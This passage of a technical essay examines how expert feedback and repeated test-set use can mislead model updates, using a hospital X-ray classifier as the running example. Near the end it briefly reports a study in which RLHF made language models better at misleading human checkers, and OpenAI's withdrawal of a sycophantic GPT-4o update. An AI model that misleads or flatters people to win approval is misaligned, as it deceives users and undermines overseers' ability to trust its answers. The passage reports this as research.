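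The error may have fallen partly because a wrong $K$ does limited damage when the model combines it with the same estimate the expert saw. Considered alone, "disappointed" ends up at 0.96, which is fine. The correction may also help for some reason unrelated to the display. Ten of the 22 participants said they hadn't considered the estimates much, and the correction improved their results too, though by less on average. Daee and colleagues do not report applying the same division to the hidden group's answers, which would have been a useful check because an improvement there could not have come from removing the display's influence.

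### When the expert isn't Bayesian

The correction can understate or overstate what the expert contributed. An expert who ignored the 0.80 and answered 0.90 from their own knowledge supplies odds of 9, and dividing by 4 removes most of that. An expert who gave the displayed estimate too much weight contributed less than the formula indicates, and may even have had evidence against it.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe such experts by adding exponents to Bayes' theorem. An exponent above 1 on the AI's output represents anchoring. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated similar weights for radiologists. If relevance and irrelevance were equally likely before anyone looked at the records, their formula becomes

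$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = b\,\log\frac{m}{1-m} + d\,\log K.$$

Daee and colleagues' correction is the case $b = d = 1$. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists gave probabilities for abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI system's probabilities. The estimates of the weights come from the 68 who read the same X-rays both ways. In the best-fitting model, the weights were $b = 0.26$ on the AI and $d = 0.88$ on the radiologist's own information.

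The table shows the two worked cases with different weights, again with a displayed probability of 0.80. Each entry is the probability the model should give after the feedback, if the expert's information is independent of the model's.

| How the expert used the display | Expert answers 0.90 | Expert answers 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it ($b=0$, $d=1$) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Like the average radiologist ($b=0.26$, $d=0.88$) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
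| Bayesian ($b=1$, $d=1$) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Over-weighted it ($b=1.5$, $d=1$) | 0.82 | 0.43 |

For the average radiologist, the naive results of 0.97 and 0.86 are more accurate than the corrected ones. An answer of 0.60 can justify raising, lowering or barely changing the estimate, depending on a weight that the practitioner cannot infer from the answer.

The low weight that radiologists gave the AI in the X-ray experiment is compatible with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The AI in the X-ray experiment was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so a Bayesian would have adjusted their assessment a long way towards the AI's. The radiologists adjusted theirs by less than that, but they still did so when the AI was wrong.

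Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same film. Division cannot correct this error. If the classifier and the radiologist both respond to the same faint line, that line counts twice even if the practitioner removes the displayed number perfectly. Independence is a much safer assumption for a question about height or keywords, where the expert's knowledge comes from outside the training data.

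A practitioner probably can't look up one weight and use it everywhere. The weights varied from one radiologist to another. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts in pathology, reports an average weight on AI advice of 0.51, with stronger anchoring under time pressure. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.26 because it uses a different measure, based on how far people move from their first judgement towards the advice. But the effect of time pressure is consistent with Rastogi and colleagues' finding that crowd workers anchored less when they had more time.

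A fixed weight may not even describe one person. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, who estimated the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. People who were fairly confident barely moved when the AI agreed with them. After "more likely over 21", the average change was close to zero among people whose first estimate was above about 0.62. People moved most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Two non-Bayesian rules predicted the answers better than a version of Bayes' theorem with adjustable weights. In one, people keep a belief that already fits the recommendation and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that does. If experts behave like this, dividing out a display that agreed with them corrects for an influence the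 display did not have. The participants were not experts, though, and they saw a verbal recommendation instead of a probability.

### When the expert is trying to steer the model

All these formulas assume that the expert reports an honest belief. A radiologist who thinks the right figure is 0.60, but sees the model stay at 0.80, might answer 0.20 to make sure the model's figure comes down.

*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of behaviour in 21 people. A program searched for the highest point of a curve by asking each participant for the curve's height at one place after another. Participants could see the curve and the program's current guess about it. Many gave heights far from the true ones, for instance exaggerating a value so that the program would explore nearby, and on average the program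 did better than it would have with true answers. In a small pilot where people could not see the program's guess, they were much less able to steer it. The untrue answers helped the search, but they would have badly misled anyone who read them as measurements of the curve.

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, built a learner that allows for steering. It treats each answer as coming from a mixture of two kinds of person:

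$$p(\text{answer}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{honest}}(\text{answer}) + \alpha\,p_{\text{steering}}(\text{answer})$$

A person who is steering chooses each answer according to where it will lead the learner next. The learner estimates $\alpha$ from the answers as they arrive. In simulations, a learner that wrongly assumed steering did markedly worse than one that correctly assumed honest answers, but the mixture did about as well as whichever assumption was correct. Ten students and researchers then helped the system find a target word by answering yes-or-no questions about whether other words were relevant. They got better results with the mixture than with a learner that treated every answer as honest.

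*In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026), a more recent paper from the group, makes fewer assumptions about how the feedback-giver reasons. It describes a program trained to choose the next experiment with the help of advice of unknown quality. The program compares the advice with the results of earlier experiments to decide how much to rely on it. It made good use of informative advice and was robust to misleading advice, but the "experts" in the tests were computer stand-ins, such as a simpler simulation of the same problem. The method also needs outcomes to compare the advice with. A hospital may get these for individual films, for example from a later CT scan, but no scan shows whether height matters.

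### Hiding the estimate instead

The practitioner can avoid the problem of weights by not showing the estimate until the expert has answered. In the study of product reviews, hiding the estimates gave a higher test error than showing and correcting them (1.749 against 1.705), but the comparison probably wasn't fair, because the sliders started at 0 for the experts who didn't see the estimates, and 0 is an anchor too. Kovach and colleagues avoided this by giving their slider no starting value.

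The software also used the hidden group's answers directly as evidence, but even an unaided answer includes the expert's starting assumption. A radiologist who thinks that about three in ten recorded items matter, and knows nothing about height, will answer 0.30. If the software enters this as odds of 3 to 7, it counts the radiologist's ignorance as evidence against height. The same division as before corrects this, with the expert's starting value in place of the model's estimate.

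The drawback of hiding the model's estimates is that experts can't concentrate on the ones that look wrong. A compromise is to have each expert answer a random sample of questions both with and without seeing the estimates, use the sample to work out how much weight that person gives them, and correct the person's other answers accordingly. This means a lot of repeated work. In one part of the X-ray experiment, each radiologist read 60 patients' films four times, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a cognitive model to infer how far people rely on an AI without first asking for an independent answer. That avoids the repetition, but the practitioner has to trust more assumptions about how people use what they see.

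## What wrong corrections do to a model, and how to screen them

Experts make mistakes even when no display has misled them. The harm a wrong correction does depends largely on how many other outputs it changes. The classifier uses the same parameters for every film, so correcting its output for one film can change its results for patients the radiologist was not considering.

### How one correction spreads

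The spread is easiest to follow in explanatory interactive learning, where the model gives reasons for its prediction and the expert corrects the reasons as well as the label. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop of four steps. First, software selects some cases. Second, the model makes a prediction for each case and explains it, usually with a heatmap. Third, the practitioner collects the expert's feedback, typically the correct label and a mark over any part of the image that should not have affected the prediction. Fourth, the practitioner revises the model, and the loop starts again.

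A common way to revise the model is to add a penalty to the loss function:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left(M_{nd}\, g_{nd}\right)^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. The term $g_{nd}$ measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for film $n$ respond to a small change in pixel $d$. The mask $M_{nd}$ is 1 where the expert has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Training therefore pushes the model to stop responding to the marked pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

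Nothing in the formula checks whether the expert marked the right place. Suppose a very simple classifier adds up two measurements, the amount of air outside the lung and the visibility of a drain, each multiplied by a weight. In the archive, each measurement has a correlation of 0.6 with the label and 0.4 with the other measurement. The classifier's response to a measurement is then just its weight, which is the same for every film. Fitting it by least squares with the penalty gives these weights:

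| Strength of penalty ($\lambda$) | Expert marks the drain | Expert marks the air |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | air 0.43, drain 0.43 | air 0.43, drain 0.43 |
| 1 | air 0.52, drain 0.20 | air 0.20, drain 0.52 |
| 9 | air 0.59, drain 0.04 | air 0.04, drain 0.59 |

As the penalty reduces one weight, the other grows to make up for it. A radiologist who marks the air by mistake, perhaps because it lies right beside the drain, makes the classifier depend almost entirely on drains. It can then hardly tell a patient with an untreated pneumothorax from a healthy one. Because the two measurements are equally good predictors in the archive, both corrected versions would get the same score on a test set of archive films, so the test could not show which radiologist was right.

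In a deep network the response differs from film to film, so a mark on one film has less effect on the others. But in one of Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, this kind of penalty overcame a misleading feature with only a few dozen marked images out of 60,000. A few dozen wrong marks might have just as strong an effect.

The practitioner can instead add copies of each film to the data, with the marked area scrambled and the label unchanged. If the radiologist marked the air, the copies show no air outside the lung but still carry the label "pneumothorax", so the classifier learns to predict pneumothorax from a drain alone.

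In *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Sabato (2022) works out the worst case for a program that learns a list of rules. The program justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier case. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that separates the two cases. For example, if the program labels a dolphin a fish because it resembles a halibut, the teacher points out that halibuts have gills and dolphins don't, and the program adds "has gills" to its rule for fish. If the teacher names a wrong feature, the rule stops covering cases it should cover.

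Suppose that the cases fall into $m$ groups and that at most $k$ of the teacher's answers break the pattern, through error or because a case is unusual. A sound rule never needs more than $m-1$ conditions, one for each other group, so the program deletes any rule that reaches $m$. Each exception can spoil or create at most one rule, and that rule can cause about $m$ mistakes before it goes. Sabato proves that the total is at most

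$$m(m-1) + mk.$$

With 20 groups, each wrong answer can therefore cause up to 20 further mistakes, though a typical one may cause far fewer. The upper limit for an earlier algorithm grew with the square of the number of exceptions.

### Six methods with good and bad feedback

Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using an expert's marks, mostly on two sets of small images. DecoyMNIST consists of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the shade and got 78.9% of the test images right, compared with 98.8% for a network trained without the squares. DecoyFMNIST uses the same design with pictures of clothing, and the corresponding figures were 58.3% and 89.1%.

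The researchers simulated the experts. Correct feedback marked the whole square and incomplete feedback marked half of it. Arbitrary feedback marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom of the image, touching neither the square nor the object. The table gives the change in test accuracy in percentage points, first for digits and then for clothing.

| Method | Correct | Incomplete | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
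| RRR: the penalty described above | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 |
| RRR-G: the same idea, using a coarser heatmap | +18.5 / +20.3 | +9.5 / +12.4 | −4.2 / +7.9 |
| RBR: a penalty that also uses each image's influence on training | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 |
| CDEP: a penalty on the marked area's contribution, traced layer by layer | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 |
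| HINT: a reward for using the object itself, which the expert marks instead | +17.7 / −0.1 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +4.1 / −3.2 |
| CE: extra copies with the marked area scrambled | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 |

With correct feedback, the best methods brought the network back to the accuracy it would have had without the squares. RRR reached 98.8% on the digits. With incomplete feedback, RRR-G lost about half its gain on the digits and CE lost most of its gain, so Friedrich and colleagues' description of incomplete feedback as nearly as good as correct feedback does not fit these two methods. The copies that CE adds still contain half the square, so the network can keep using it.

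Arbitrary feedback contains no information, so it should change nothing. RBR got much worse on average, but its results on the digits varied by about 40 points between five runs, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs and worked in others. CDEP gained almost as much from meaningless marks on the digits as from correct ones, so most of its improvement cannot have come from the expert's knowledge. This should worry practitioners more than RBR's result, because anyone who saw only the higher score would probably have credited the expert.

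None of the simulated experts marked the digit or the garment as irrelevant, which would be equivalent to the radiologist marking the air. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much damage the worst kind of wrong mark does to a real network.

The methods did less well on real medical images. In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion photographs, some benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them. The ordinary network got 88.4% right on test images without patches. No method improved on this, and with RBR accuracy fell to 80.3%. Friedrich and colleagues still see a benefit, because the corrected networks' heatmaps highlighted the patches less. With RRR, the highlighted share of the patch area fell from 33% to 17%.

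That evidence is weak, because RRR trains the network to produce exactly those heatmaps. On LIME's maps, which the training doesn't use, the share only fell from 64% to 59%. The paper's supplement has a more direct test. The ordinary network scored 93.0% when the benign test images contained patches, 4.6 points more than without them, so the patches were evidently helping it. After correction with RRR, the difference was 6.1 points, so the network seems to have relied on the patches at least as much as before, even though its heatmaps had improved.

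The corrected heatmaps did help the researchers find a problem they hadn't known about. With the patches less prominent, they noticed that the network was also using dark corners in some of the photographs.

Simulated feedback is fairly common in this field. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey of 15 studies of people debugging language-processing models, four studies simulated the feedback, ten used real people, and one didn't report which.

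### Fixes that help one case and harm others

A correction can be right about one case and still make the model worse. Suppose the hospital's classifier misses a pneumothorax because it gives the film a probability of 0.35, and the alarm threshold is 0.50. The radiologist rightly says the film should have raised an alarm, and the practitioner lowers the threshold to 0.35. If 45 of the 900 disease-free films in the test set have probabilities between 0.35 and 0.50, the lower threshold catches one more patient but causes 45 more false alarms.

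Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied how often this kind of narrow focus misleads people. They recruited 25 researchers and students who knew some machine learning and gave each of them a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was trained on 400 reviews, with another 100 for validation and 2,500 for testing. Each participant decided whether the classifier should keep using each of 56 words. For each word, they saw ten short extracts containing it and the classifier's F1 score on the validation reviews with and without it. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.

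Participants removed 28 words on average. The validation score rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but the score on the test reviews, which they never saw, fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), which is a little puzzling, since an average fall of 0.011 with the reported standard deviation of 0.019 would normally be significant in a group of 25. Either way, an hour of sensible-looking changes did not improve the average score on the test reviews.

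The work took only about 17 minutes per person in the experiment, but a team that does this every month could waste far more time.

The display may have encouraged the mistake. Keeping or removing a word appeared to change the score by four or five points on average, but with 100 reviews, a handful of them can produce a difference of that size. Participants also gave their own sense of how emotional a word was about three times as much weight as they gave the score.

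Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different data, classifiers and strategies. One simulated user worked much like the radiologists at the monthly meeting, starting with the most badly misclassified document and changing features until the model labeled it correctly. The researchers expected this strategy to do worst, but it had no significant effect on average. The simulation kept or dropped each set of changes as a whole, which may have removed some of the worst fixes.

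The amount of data mattered more than the strategy. Feature changes helped the classifier slightly when it had 500 documents for training and validation, and harmed it slightly when it had 5,000. This fits the earlier experiments with emails and product reviews, in which people's choice of words improved classifiers that had little training data. It also fits Chen and colleagues' point that a large dataset may already imply an expert's general rule.

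### Filtering out unreliable people

If some experts are often wrong, the practitioner could try to identify them and ignore their corrections. In *Some people aren't worth listening to*, Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020) simulated this for a classifier that sorts emails or news articles by topic. One of five users labelled each document, and the classifier trained on those labels. Reliable users always gave the right label, noisy users picked one at random, and confused users made the same mistakes every time, such as labelling every medical email "computer graphics".

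One noisy user in five hardly mattered, but one confused user did substantial damage. With four topics, a noisy user who receives a fifth of the medical emails sends only 5% of all medical emails to each wrong topic, while the confused user sends the whole 20% to "computer graphics". A radiologist who always mistakes skin folds for pneumothoraces is therefore likely to do more harm than one who makes the same number of careless errors.

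The filter gave each user a trust score:

$$T_i = \frac{\text{number of user } i\text{'s labels that match the classifier's}}{\text{number of labels from user } i}$$

To deal with confused users, the program accepted labels only from people whose score was above the group's average. On news articles, this worked as well as knowing in advance who was reliable. On emails it worked less well, and occasionally worse than accepting everyone's labels. Lockhart and colleagues think the classifier's early mistakes sometimes gave reliable users low scores. The program then rejected those users' labels, which could have corrected the classifier.

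The score measures agreement with the classifier, which is a serious problem for expert feedback. A radiologist who keeps pointing out pneumothoraces without a drain disagrees with the classifier where it is wrong and is trusted less as a result, while a colleague who accepts whatever the classifier suggests gets a perfect score. Rejecting everyone below the average also excludes somebody in almost any group, even if everyone in it is reliable.

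### When the updated model shapes the next corrections

After an update, the radiologists review the new version's output. If they accept some of its errors, those errors become training labels, and the next version learns them.

Let $e_t$ be the share of drain-free pneumothoraces that version $t$ misses. Suppose that a version trained on perfect labels would miss a share $b$, and that a share $c$ of each version's misses come back labelled "no pneumothorax" and reappear in the next version. If each version trains only on the newest labels, then

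$$e_{t+1} = b + c\,e_t, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad \frac{b}{1-c}.$$

With $b$ = 10% and $c$ = 1/3, roughly the rate at which readers followed wrong advice in the Milan experiment, the miss rate settles at 15%. With $c$ = 0.8 it settles at 50%. The classifier would then miss 50 out of 100 such pneumothoraces, but the radiologists would catch only 10 of those misses and file the other 40 as healthy, so most of the misses would not show up in the hospital's records.

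Real feedback loops are more complicated than this, but researchers in healthcare have identified the same danger. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out that when an imperfect model changes clinicians' decisions, it also changes the data that later models learn from. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), they warn that updates are essential when patients or policies change, but can amplify a model's errors unless someone works to prevent this. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) likewise describe updates to clinical models as both necessary and a source of new risks.

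Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, treat each round of training and use as an operation that turns one distribution of data into the next. They give conditions under which the model's errors spread out without limit, and others under which the errors shrink towards zero. In such a loop, errors can shrink because the data have come to match the model's predictions, so smaller errors do not necessarily mean that the model has improved.

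*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found, in tests on image and language tasks, that retraining a model on its own output can make it both more useful and more biased. The loops were more stable when the model's outputs resembled random samples from the data. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of unclear film show a pneumothorax. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels all of them "pneumothorax", so the next training set has no films of this kind labelled as negative. If it instead gives that answer 70% of the time, the proportion stays right, but it mislabels more individual films.

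Treatment can create a feedback loop even if every label is accurate. Suppose patients with certain signs have a 40% risk of sepsis, and early antibiotics halve it. A model predicts the 40% risk, doctors treat these patients, and only 20% develop sepsis. A model retrained on the new records predicts a risk of 20%. If doctors then stop giving the antibiotics, the true risk returns to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem.

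One response is to leave the affected patients out. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could reduce the bias. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show when it is safe to monitor a model using only patients who received no extra treatment. This approach works if treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well without the treatment, or if the difference between them stays constant over time. It also requires separate data for updating and monitoring the model. If doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain, and a decline in the model's performance takes longer to detect.

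Language models can go through a similar loop when developers train them on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages. Training the model to win approval made it more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points. Collecting more approval from the same people would have rewarded the same persuasiveness.

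In April 2025, a related problem led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release. The update had made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users rated answers honestly, but their ratings recorded what they liked, which is a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

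### Screening corrections before they reach the model

The hospital team can run several checks on each correction before training on it. None of the studies above tested all of these checks together, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

A second radiologist can judge the same film without seeing the first one's answer or the classifier's. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of films and are both wrong on only 1%. Having a third, equally accurate radiologist settle the disagreements lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8% and takes about 2.2 readings per film. Lockhart and colleagues mention a family of statistical methods, descended from a 1979 algorithm by Dawid and Skene, that combine several people's labels into a best estimate. These methods need more than one opinion per case, which the simulated users in Lockhart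 and colleagues' paper didn't provide.

Second opinions help much less when most radiologists would misread the film. If 60% of radiologists would mistake a particular skin fold for a pneumothorax, a majority vote of three will be wrong 65% of the time. The team needs better evidence for these films, such as a CT scan.

The practitioner can also check each radiologist by mixing in films whose answers CT has already confirmed, without saying which ones they are. This avoids the flaw in Lockhart and colleagues' trust score, because it compares the radiologist with the truth instead of with the classifier. But the practitioner has to choose films that test for particular mistakes. If 2% of films have a misleading skin fold, a random sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of containing one. If the practitioner includes five such films, a radiologist who misreads them half the time has a 97% chance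 of misreading at least one. Every hidden film takes up time that the radiologist could have spent on a new case.

Next, the practitioner can preview how the correction would affect other cases. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, warn that an update meant to improve a model can introduce new errors, which an overall score may hide. An update that corrects errors on 12 films but introduces errors on nine others reduces the total by three, the same as an update that corrects three and introduces none. The preview should list the films the model would newly get right and those it would newly get wrong, and show important groups, such as patients without drains, separately.

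*Orbit* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides a preview of this kind for systems that rank products or videos. In its example, a product manager complains that a search for "30 quart coolers" returns coolers of other sizes. An engineer gives exact matches more weight and immediately sees the new ranking beside the old one, along with the effect on other searches and on overall measures. The researchers tested the tool with twelve industry practitioners and found that it helped them explore more options, make better-informed decisions and notice trade-offs. This is encouraging evidence about how people worked, but a better process doesn't guarantee a better model.

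In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants previewed the effect of every change on 100 validation reviews before deciding on it, but their classifiers still didn't improve on new reviews. A preview needs far more than 100 cases, and they should come from the training or validation data, because every look at the test films makes the test score less trustworthy.

Friedrich and colleagues' results suggest also training a version with meaningless corrections for comparison. If random marks raise the score as much as the radiologists' marks do, as they nearly did with CDEP, the improvement comes from the training method. This takes one extra training run per comparison, or several if results vary as much between runs as they did with RBR.

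Some wrong corrections will get through screening, so the practitioner must be able to find and remove them. *FeedbackLogs* (2023) proposes a written record that links each piece of feedback to the resulting update, the stage of development when the practitioner made that update, and the update's measured effect. It also recommends noting when feedback was too subjective or vague to translate easily into an update. With such a record, the team can remove one radiologist's corrections, retrain, and see what changes. Friedrich and colleagues' small networks took between 1.5 and 20 minutes to train, so a team could repeat this for every expert. Retraining a large model that many times may be too expensive.

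Removing a correction can also undo good work. When a rule grows too long, Sabato's program deletes the whole rule, including any sound conditions the teacher added, and then has to relearn them. The hospital team would face the same problem if it withdrew the skin-fold correction after six months, because the radiologists would have made their later corrections in response to versions of the classifier that already contained it.

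## Why repeated looks at test results cause overfitting

Screening out unsound corrections doesn't make the hospital team's test score trustworthy, because the team still chose the remaining ones by looking at the same 1,000 films it uses for scoring. How far the score can differ from the population score depends on how often the team looks at the results and how much it learns each time.

### One look

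Suppose the team settles on a model, scores it once on $n$ test cases and never uses those cases again. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the test score is off by more than $e$:

$$P\bigl(|\text{test score} - \text{population score}| > e\bigr) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2)$$

If the team will accept a chance $d$ of a larger error, it needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}.$$

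Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, start from this formula to tell developers how much test data they need. A team needs about 2,050 cases for an estimate that is within three points with 95% confidence, and four times as many to halve the tolerated error.

With 1,000 films the formula gives a margin of 4.3 points. This is wider than the two points calculated earlier from the standard error because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a model of any accuracy, so the margin has to be wide enough for the least favourable accuracy.

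### Many models chosen in advance

Now suppose the team builds $k$ versions before it scores any of them. The chance that at least one score is off by more than $e$ can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound, and it changes the required size to

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/d)}{2e^2}.$$

The number of versions appears only inside the logarithm, so adding versions loosens the guarantee slowly. With 1,000 films, the guarantee is 4.3 points for one version, 6.4 for a hundred and 9.4 for a million. About 2,250 films would keep it at 4.3 points for a hundred versions.

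Picking the winner still inflates its score within those limits. Take 100 independent models that would all get 80% of new cases right. On 1,000 test cases, each score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.26 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores about $80 + 2.5 \times 1.26 \approx 83\%$ on the test, but 80% on new cases.

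Versions of one classifier mostly get the same films right and wrong, so their results are rarely independent. If the correlation between any two versions' results on a film is 0.9, the top-scoring version's expected advantage shrinks from about three points to about one.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings on the test set as common practice. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined research on models that learn to place similar images close together. In most of the papers, the researchers used no validation set, checked test accuracy at intervals during training, and reported the best figure.

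### When each model depends on earlier scores

The union bound adds up chances over a list of models that somebody could have written down before collecting the test cases. A team that looks at one score before building the next version has no such list. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that changing a model in response to a test score makes the model depend on the test data, so the usual guarantee no longer applies.

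The team can try to rescue the argument by listing every version it might have built. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, picture the possibilities as a tree, with a branch for each answer the team could receive. A score on 1,000 films can take 1,001 values, so there are up to 1,001 possible second versions and about a million possible third versions. By the twelfth there are about $1001^{11}$. The union bound over this longer list gives

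$$e = \sqrt{\frac{11\ln 1001 + \ln(2/d)}{2n}} \approx 0.20.$$

After a year of monthly scores, the guaranteed margin of error is 20 points, compared with 5.6 points for twelve versions fixed in advance. After 100 versions it is 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

This calculation is pessimistic, because no team would build a different model for each of 1,001 scores. A team that checks only whether the score went up has two possible reactions, so its list of possible models is far shorter. But the weak guarantee partly reflects a real problem. Blum and Hardt describe a way to raise a test score without learning anything about the task, and Hardt later published code for a slightly stronger version.

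The attack starts with 100 random models. Each randomly labels every possible film "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", and always gives the same film the same label. The attacker submits all 100 models, sees each one's total score on the 1,000 test films, and reverses the answers of any model that scored below 50%. The final model takes a majority vote of the 100 models after these reversals.

The arithmetic has two steps. A guesser's score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000} \approx 1.58$ points, and its average distance from 50%, in either direction, is 0.8 times that, or 1.26 points. After the reversals, the guessers are therefore right on about 51.26% of the test films. On any one test film, about 51.26 of the 100 votes are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right when the number of correct votes exceeds 50, which has probability

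$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.26}{5}\right) \approx 0.60,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The model scores about 60% on the test films. For a new film, all the votes are still coin tosses, so it scores 50%.

In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the poor guessers instead of reversing them. About 50 votes remain, and the score is about 57%. The code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reverses the poor guessers. The table compares this version with keeping only the best guesser, again on 1,000 test cases.

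| Random guessers | Best single guesser | Majority vote | Either one on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The attacker fixes all the guessers in advance, so only the majority vote depends on earlier scores. This one adaptive step is enough to break the union bound's guarantee. With 100 guessers, the majority vote's score is ten points too high, while the bound for 101 fixed models would allow an error of only 6.4 points.

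The best guesser's advantage grows like $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$, and the majority vote's grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst possible inflation is smaller when there are more classes. With $m$ classes it is at most about $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, unless $k$ is very large. The worst possible inflation is therefore largest for yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", which have only two classes.

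When the hospital team accumulates small changes that each raised the test score, it does something similar to building a classifier from coin tosses. Suppose every month's fix alters the classifier's answer on 20 borderline test films, a different 20 each time, and each alteration is as likely to create an error as to correct one. Such a fix is worthless, but by chance it will typically raise or lower the number of correct answers by three or four. If the team keeps the fix only when the score rises, it gains an average of 1.8 correct answers a month. After a year the test score has risen by about two points, but the classifier is no better for new patients.

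### What individual errors reveal

So far the team has seen only total scores. The radiologists see much more, because they go through the misclassified films one by one.

A total score on 1,000 films is one of 1,001 numbers, so it carries less than 10 bits of information. If the classifier is 90% accurate, the list of its 100 errors is one of about $6 \times 10^{139}$ possible lists and carries 464 bits. Since there are only two labels, anyone who has the classifier's predictions and the list of errors can work out the label of every test film. In the worst case, a program could then memorise the answers and score 100%. After a single report of which films were classified correctly, the tree argument guarantees only that a score is within 59 points of the true accuracy, which is as poor as its guarantee after 100 total scores.

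Radiologists overfit by noticing patterns, not by memorising a thousand labels. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) points out that overfitting can happen whenever an algorithm or a person gains insight from data, whether to fit parameters or to decide what to try next.

Suppose the radiologists discuss 20 possible fixes with the misclassified films in front of them, and each fix would change the model's answers on 20 borderline films. They recommend the one that would correct the most errors. Even if all 20 fixes are worthless, the model with the best of them will classify about eight more test films correctly, which raises its score by 0.8 points. A single worthless fix chosen without seeing the films would gain less than 0.2 points on average, even if the team discarded it whenever the score fell. The hospital's records for that month would show one new version and one new score, although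 the team had compared 20 fixes, so counting scored versions understates how heavily a team has used its test set.

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for practitioners, Ng (2022) warns that people overfit the cases they read faster than the cases they use only for scoring. He recommends dividing the validation set in two. If a model gets 1,000 of 5,000 validation cases wrong, he would put 500 cases, including about 100 errors, into an "Eyeball" set for people to read. The other 4,500 would form a "Blackbox" set, which software scores and nobody reads. If the score on the Eyeball set starts improving much faster than the score on the Blackbox set, the team has overfitted the Eyeball set and needs new cases to read.

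This works best with plenty of data. Ng considers 10 errors very few to learn from and about 50 enough for a good sense of where a model goes wrong. If the hospital split its 1,000 films in half, each half would contain only about five of the missed pneumothoraces without a drain.

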